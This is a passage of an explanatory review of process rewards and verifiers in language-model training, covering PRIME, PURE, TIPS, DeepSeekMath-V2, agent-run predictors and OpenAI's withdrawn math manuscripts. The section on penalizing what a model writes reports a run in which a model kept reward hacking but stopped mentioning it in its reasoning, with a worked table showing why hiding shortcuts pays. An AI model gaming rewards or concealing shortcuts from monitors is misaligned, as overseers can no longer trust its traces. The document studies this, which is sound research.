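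Jia and colleagues prove that training on exact progress rewards leads to the same best model as training on final answers, no matter which model's success rates define the values. Rewarding the value itself can lead to a worse model. In the example, once a model had replaced 48 with 24, it could collect a reward of 0.9 again and again by repeating itself.

Since the total differs from the final-answer reward only by a constant, progress rewards help only if training credits each step with its own progress instead of giving every token the total. The choice of model for measuring progress also matters. A very strong model would recover from the 48 mistake every time, and a very weak one would fail from every prefix, so neither would detect the mistake. Setlur and colleagues used a separate model of suitable ability and reported accuracy more than 6% higher than with an ORM, with five to six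 times the sample efficiency.

Measuring progress also takes a lot of compute. With eight rollouts from each prefix, the standard error of the difference between two values can reach 0.25, so eight rollouts can reliably detect only large changes. A trained model can predict progress with less compute, but its errors may not cancel out, and the possible loss in Jia and colleagues' bound grows with the number of steps.

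### Implicit rewards and the weakest step

PRIME, a method that Ganqu Cui and colleagues published in 2025, gets step rewards without step labels. It trains a second language model so that one number, summed over a trace, predicts whether the final answer is right. For each token the number is

β ln(p / p₀)

where p is the probability that the second model gives the token, p₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model, and β sets the scale. If the second model gives 24 a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token earns 0.69β. If the probabilities for 48 are 0.1 and 0.4, it earns −1.39β. The sum needs only final-answer labels, so PRIME can keep updating the second model on new traces while the main model trains. This answers DeepSeek's objections about labelling and makes retraining part of the normal process. PRIME reached the same training reward as final answers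 alone in 40% of the steps.

But implicit rewards do not reliably locate errors. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) list F1 scores on ProcessBench of 34.5 for a related verifier that PRIME's developers trained on outcomes alone and 56.5 for a PRM trained on human labels. Their own implicit verifier, trained on 197,000 solutions, scored 41.5. PRIME may therefore speed up training through something other than identifying false steps, such as more frequent feedback.

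PURE, a 2025 method by Jie Cheng and colleagues, changes how training combines step scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Emadi points out that this is a poor fit for reasoning. If 100 steps are each correct with probability 0.99, the expected sum is 99 out of 100, but the chance that all are correct is 37%. A sum also rewards padding. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, adding another step at 0.9 raises the total from 2.8 to 3.7.

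PURE credits each step with the lowest score from that point on. In the example, the first three steps get 0.1 and the last gets 0.9, and padding the solution doesn't change this credit. Cheng and colleagues found that training with the sum of the scores collapsed almost immediately, while training with the minimum matched the performance of final-answer rewards in about 30% as many training steps. Their best model also used final-answer rewards on 10% of the problems, because a model trained with the PRM alone could still exploit it.

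Using the minimum step score works as poorly for self-correction in training as it does in ranking, because every step up to and including a mistake gets the mistake's low score, even if the model later corrects it. A progress reward would give the correction full credit.

### A comparison in a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K without using a learned reward. GSM8K's reference solutions include the intermediate calculations, and the step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched one of them, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They tested this reward, a final-answer reward and three mixtures of the two. They also assessed whether the reasoning was logically sound on 45 of the questions.

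| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Logically sound traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1 | 56 |
| Final answer only | 53.8 | 40 |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3 | not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4 | not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1 | 60 |
| Steps only | 63.7 | 22 |

Step rewards alone gave the highest accuracy, 10 points above final-answer rewards. But only about 10 of the 45 traces were sound, compared with 18 after training on final answers and 27 with the mixture that gave steps 90% of the weight. This is the opposite of the abstract's claim that step rewards also led to more valid reasoning. The model trained only on steps wrote long solutions that contradicted themselves, although the individual calculations were often right. A small weight on the final answer seems to have discouraged this, though 45 questions are too few for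 a precise comparison.

The experiment doesn't test credit assignment either. Palandye and colleagues combined the step scores into one number per trace, and GRPO applied it to every token, so a false step got the same score as the true steps around it. The advantage more likely came from partial credit. The model wrote five traces per question, so on a question it solves 5% of the time, all five fail in 77% of groups, and the model then learns nothing from a final-answer reward. A step reward can still score a nearly correct attempt above a hopeless one. The reference calculations also gave the model information beyond the final answer, and researchers seldom have such calculations for harder problems.

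### Training a verifier for proofs

A proof may have no final answer to check, so DeepSeek returned to learned verification in DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. The verifier reads a whole proof, lists its faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek first trained the verifier to match experts' scores.

A verifier rewarded for matching the correct score could still justify that score with faults that didn't exist in the proof. DeepSeek therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and included its rating in the first verifier's reward. The second verifier's average quality rating for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and the first verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

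DeepSeek then trained the proof-writing model on the verifier's scores. Part of the model's reward depended on how accurately it assessed its own proof, so it earned a higher reward for identifying a fault than for labelling a flawed proof complete. As the proofs improved, DeepSeek had the verifiers label new ones by running many checks and confirming the reported faults. In the last rounds, this replaced human labelling.

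DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so training on a learned reward can work when a second check limits the loophole in that reward. However, the verifier gave one score to the whole proof instead of rewarding each step. This let DeepSeek judge the reasoning without defining a step, but it did not solve the credit assignment problem of working out how much each step contributed to the result.

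### Learning to check steps from final answers

Fan and colleagues found that a verifier can learn to check steps without being rewarded for its step labels. Their method, TIPS (thinking-induced process supervision), gives a model a problem and a proposed solution. The model reasons about the solution, labels each step as valid or invalid, and judges whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if its judgment of the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward, but GRPO reinforces everything in a successful response, including the checks that led to the right judgment.

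TIPS used only 3,200 solutions with final-answer labels. The table shows F1 for finding the first error on ProcessBench and accuracy when choosing among eight solutions.

| Verifier | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, after TIPS | 77.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | 60.3 | 72.8 |
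| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after TIPS | 85.2 | 73.3 |

The reasoning version of the 4B model gained almost 25 points at finding errors. It scored higher than every trained PRM in the comparison, including Qwen's 72B PRM, and came close to o1-mini's 87.9. It gained only half a point at choosing among solutions, so here too finding errors and selecting answers were largely separate skills.

Training raised the instruct model's F1 by 13.9 points when it reasoned in writing before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give them immediately. The lack of written reasoning may also explain why implicit rewards do worse with the same kind of labels, since an implicit verifier scores tokens directly.

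Fan and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on information. The reasoning must contain at least this much information about which steps are correct:

(uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to judging errors) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the correctness of every step is known)

If right and wrong solutions are equally common and the model can't tell them apart at first, the first term is 1 bit. An error rate of 10% makes the second term 0.47 bits. If the third is 0.2 bits, the reasoning contains at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. The bound can never exceed 1 bit, because the outcome has only two possibilities. Identifying one false step among eight equally likely ones takes 3 bits, so the theory explains why some checking of steps should appear, but not why the trained model locates errors so well. That ability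 probably depends on what the model had already learned before TIPS.

The results with other models fit this explanation. An ordinary 7B Qwen model quickly improved at judging final answers, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had found a shortcut for predicting the outcome. A version of the same model distilled from R1 improved at both. The gains were also smaller on agent tasks, where a run can fail because the agent omitted an action rather than because a step was wrong. They averaged 2.5 to 5.4 points.

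TIPS is strong evidence that final-answer labels can produce a good step verifier when the starting model reasons well. Fan and colleagues did not use the verifier to train another model, so they did not test whether its step labels would remain reliable when used as rewards.

### Penalizing what the model writes

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* recommends that training penalize the process as well as the outcome, but this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

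Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. About 80 of the 126 appeared in the reasoning, down from 89, and about 46 did not, up from 11. By this estimate, openly discussed shortcuts fell by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones quadrupled. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behavior got worse.

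In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the figures may not carry over to larger runs.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive. Suppose an honest solution passes its tests 50% of the time, a shortcut passes 90% of the time, and each pass earns a reward of 1. One training scheme subtracts 0.5 when the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Another ignores the reasoning and inspects the finished program instead. It catches half of the shortcuts and gives those no reward.

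| Behavior | Average reward with the penalty on wording | Average reward with the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning omits | 0.90 | 0.45 |

With the penalty on wording, the best choice by far is to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning brings no advantage under the inspection, which makes honesty the best choice.

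The same distinction applies to mathematical steps. A program that tests whether 24 is divisible by 6 and 8 checks a fact, and rephrasing the line about 48 cannot change the result. A reward for reasoning that sounds careful, or a penalty for expressing doubt, depends on the wording, so the model can score better by leaving out the doubt and keeping the error. It may also do part of the work without writing it down, which can remove signs of trouble from the trace without fixing the mistake. People and verifiers who read the trace then have less evidence that something went wrong.

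A PRM has features of both. Its developers want it to reward correct steps, but it can judge correctness only from the text. If the PRM can't tell a sound argument from an unsound one, training will reinforce both equally. Exact checks, or a second verifier like DeepSeek's, make this less likely. Google avoids the problem by not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning, but a developer who follows that rule strictly can't penalize false steps either.

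## Evidence from software agents and AI-written mathematics

Most of the experiments so far used questions with known answers, where a mistake only wastes tokens. A software agent is a language model that uses tools to run programs, search files, send messages or change records, and then reads the results. Some of its mistakes may be irreversible, such as refunding the wrong customer. But the tools also return evidence that the model did not write. If an agent has wrongly taken 48 as the least common multiple of 6 and 8, it can run a short program that searches the numbers up to 100 for the first multiple of both. The program will print 24 regardless of what the agent wrote earlier.

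This evidence helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) notes that a misread tool result can misdirect later actions, as a calculation error can, and that cooperating agents can pass such mistakes to each other. The evidence can also come too late, as it usually did for the models in *TuringSpace*.

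### Predicting how a run will end

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) reports that agent runs often take between 10 and more than 100 turns and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Late turns tend to require the most computation because the model processes the whole history again at each turn. If each turn adds 5,000 tokens, the model would process about 6.4 million tokens over 50 turns, three-quarters of them after turn 25. Storing earlier computations reduces this work, but stopping a failing run halfway can still save more than half of the computation.

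Gill and colleagues built a predictor called Precog-RM, which compares an unfinished run with finished runs of the same task:

1. An embedding model turns each action, and each response from the environment, into a list of numbers.
2. A small trained network combines these lists into one point that represents the run.
3. A program averages the points of some successful runs, typically four, and does the same for some failed ones.
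4. The new run's predicted chance of success depends on its distance to each average.

If d₁ is the distance to the successes and d₂ the distance to the failures, the predicted chance of success is

exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂))

Distances of 1 and 3 give a prediction of 0.88. With a threshold of 0.9, the program stops a run only when the prediction is above 0.9 or below 0.1, so it would let this run continue.

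Gill and colleagues tested the method with three models on customer service (Tau2-Bench), function calling (BFCLv3) and medical diagnosis (AgentClinic). They kept only tasks that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and compared runs of the same task. A predictor therefore can't do well just by recognizing hard tasks, which makes this a fairer test than those used to evaluate many of the probes of internal activity.

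With a threshold of 0.9, Precog-RM stopped 45% of the customer service runs and 37% of the function-calling runs. Its predictions were correct for 84% and 90% of the stopped runs, and stopping them saved 20% and 16% of all steps. Wrong predictions therefore ended about 7% and 4% of all runs. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 roughly doubled the savings but reduced accuracy to 74% and 77%. A calibrated predictor would have been right at least 80% of the time at that threshold, so Precog-RM was somewhat overconfident.

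These stops include predicted successes as well as predicted failures. A deployed agent that will probably succeed still has to finish the task, or the customer would never get the refund. The savings in ordinary use would therefore be smaller than 20% and 16%.

On AgentClinic, predictions from unfinished runs were close to chance at every threshold, although the program stopped only 25% of runs at the 0.8 threshold. Gill and colleagues explain that the model often reaches a diagnosis from its own medical knowledge, so its questions and test orders are of little use for predicting the outcome. When they stopped the model from ordering tests, 62% to 83% of the cases showed no confirmed drop in success. But they had already excluded those cases from the evaluation, so the model's medical knowledge can explain only part of the failure.

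Precog-RM uses only actions and responses, not the model's reasoning. In customer service runs by one Qwen model, adding the reasoning did not improve a simpler classifier (its AUC was 0.906 with the reasoning and 0.910 without it). Gill and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on AgentClinic, where a wrong belief about the illness might appear in the reasoning before it affects any action.

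The predictor also can't locate the first error, because it ignores the order of the steps. A version that was given each step's position did worse. On benchmarks it wasn't trained on, the network did no better than an untrained copy. The predictor also needs finished runs of the same task for comparison, but a deployed agent may get each request only once.

Reinforcement learning is a better fit because the model attempts each task many times. Gill and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on retail customer service. When the program stopped a run, it used the run's predicted outcome as the reward. The table shows some of their settings.

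| Early stopping | Training computation saved (%) | Success after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0 |
| Threshold 0.8, 4 of every 16 runs always finish | 10.1 | 35.6 |
| Threshold 0.8, example runs collected in advance | 47.3 | 31.9 |
| Threshold 0.7, example runs collected in advance | 63.0 | 28.3 |

The model succeeded 20.8% of the time before training, so the setting that saved 47.3% of the computation kept 78% of the improvement. Gill and colleagues emphasize that this setting's result is within one standard deviation of ordinary training, but that is a lenient test with only three training runs per setting. Five of their six settings scored below ordinary training, so stopping early probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

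None of the three benchmarks has agents write software. Coding agents can get more frequent feedback from compilers and tests. This feedback might make failures easier to predict, but it also gives the agents more chances to recover.

### Checking an agent's intermediate results

Precog-RM predicts whether a run will succeed without judging whether any step is correct. Xu and colleagues' verifier, from November 2026, checks what they call artifacts, which are specific objects an agent produces during a run, such as an equation, a citation or a version of a program. The verifier compares each artifact with the task's conditions and the recorded evidence. It ignores the surrounding explanation, so rewriting that in a more confident tone does not change the score. This avoids one of the problems with rewards that depend on wording.

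The checks differ by subject. For questions about documents, the verifier looks for the passage that supports a claim. For code, it tracks the versions of the program and reruns the developer's tests. For mathematics, it checks numerical equations. Each score goes to the step that produced the artifact, and the scores for a whole run add up to at most 1. If p is the process score for a step and E is the score for the final answer, the step's reward is

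(1 − w)p, plus wE if it is the last step

Training uses only the final answer (w = 1) for the first 50 updates and then draws w at random for each group of runs.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that passing a check establishes only the property it tests. In the mistaken solution to the divisibility problem, a checker that tests numerical equations would accept 6 × 8 = 48 and 16 + 12 − 2 = 26 but miss the false claim about common multiples. Similarly, rerunning a program's tests can't reveal a bug that the tests don't cover.

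Process scores can help most when every run in a group fails, because the final answers then provide no training signal in GRPO. Suppose 16 runs fail, half with a total process score of 0.4 and half with 0.2. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the first step of each run gets an advantage of about +1 or −1. This value is nearly the same whether process scores have 10% or 90% of the weight, because the division cancels the weight. The update therefore favors the better-supported failures as strongly as ordinary training favors right answers when half the runs succeed. This is useful if the supported results bring the agent closer to a solution, but it could also train the agent to produce many results that are easy to check.

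On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several sources, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model reached 60.18% accuracy with the verifier and 57.73% with ordinary GRPO. The 2.45-point gain is modest, and final accuracy does not show whether the agent made fewer early errors, corrected more of them or searched better. The verifier scores a run only after it ends, so unlike interwhen, it can't stop a mistake before it leads to an irreversible action.

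### The 722 manuscripts

An open problem in research mathematics has no known answer to compare with the model's, so a person or a program has to check the argument itself.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and organized the results into 372 groups. The results include work on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, and on how many colors it takes to color the plane. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

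OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. In a notice described in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company attributed all three withdrawals to a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a topic in algebraic geometry.

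A sign error is a very local mistake. In the divisibility problem, changing 16 + 12 − 4 to 16 + 12 + 4 changes the answer from 24 to 32, even though the counts of multiples are all correct. A program that compares answers with the correct one would reject 32 immediately. In a proof, however, the rest of the argument can look sound, and later work can use the false result as a premise. The two dependent manuscripts failed in this way, just as later steps in a trace fail when they build on a false line.

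OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. Some errors in finished arguments can therefore be fixed, and a flawed proof does not always mean the theorem is false. A spokesperson said the company withdraws a paper when it can't fix the error.

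### What the computer-checked proofs add

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A complete Lean proof would probably have exposed the sign error. OpenAI warns in its description of the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some results without Lean code "could have issues".

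The three withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable. About 55% of the papers had no code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would fall in that group more often than not. Three unrelated errors would all fall there about 17% of the time, and these withdrawals all came from one error. A better reason to trust the papers with code is that Lean checks every step of a formal proof.

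That guarantee applies only to the theorem in the code. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, quotes a passage from Xena about 290 theorems with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. Xena adds that OpenAI never described the code as covering every main theorem. The post recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody has done this systematically for OpenAI's collection.

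This still leaves about 250 theorems whose code does state the main result. Seven Lean experts conclude in the post *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). Such results are hard to reconcile with the idea that errors inevitably ruin long reasoning. To produce them over hours of reasoning, the model must make very few serious errors or repair most of them.

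### Why the manuscripts give no failure rate

The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three of 722 papers) does not measure how often the model's arguments fail. It counts only errors that were found within a day and were serious enough for withdrawal, and a single error accounts for all three cases. Experts may need months to find a subtle mistake in a long proof. Including the 14 revised papers raises the figure to 2.4%, but some of those revisions were unrelated to a false step.

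The published papers are also a selected group, with results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. On some of the other problems the model may have made no progress, and on others it may have written a flawed proof that OpenAI rejected before publication. These cases have very different implications for whether a model can recognize its own errors.

Finally, a manuscript does not show how the model arrived at it. The model may have made the sign error early and built on it for hours, or introduced it while writing up a correct argument. It may also have made and corrected dozens of other mistakes. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 results, and a summary can leave out those corrections. Mathematicians would have to check a random sample of all the model's attempts, including the unpublished ones, to estimate a failure rate, and they would also need the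 full traces to measure how often the model recovers from errors.
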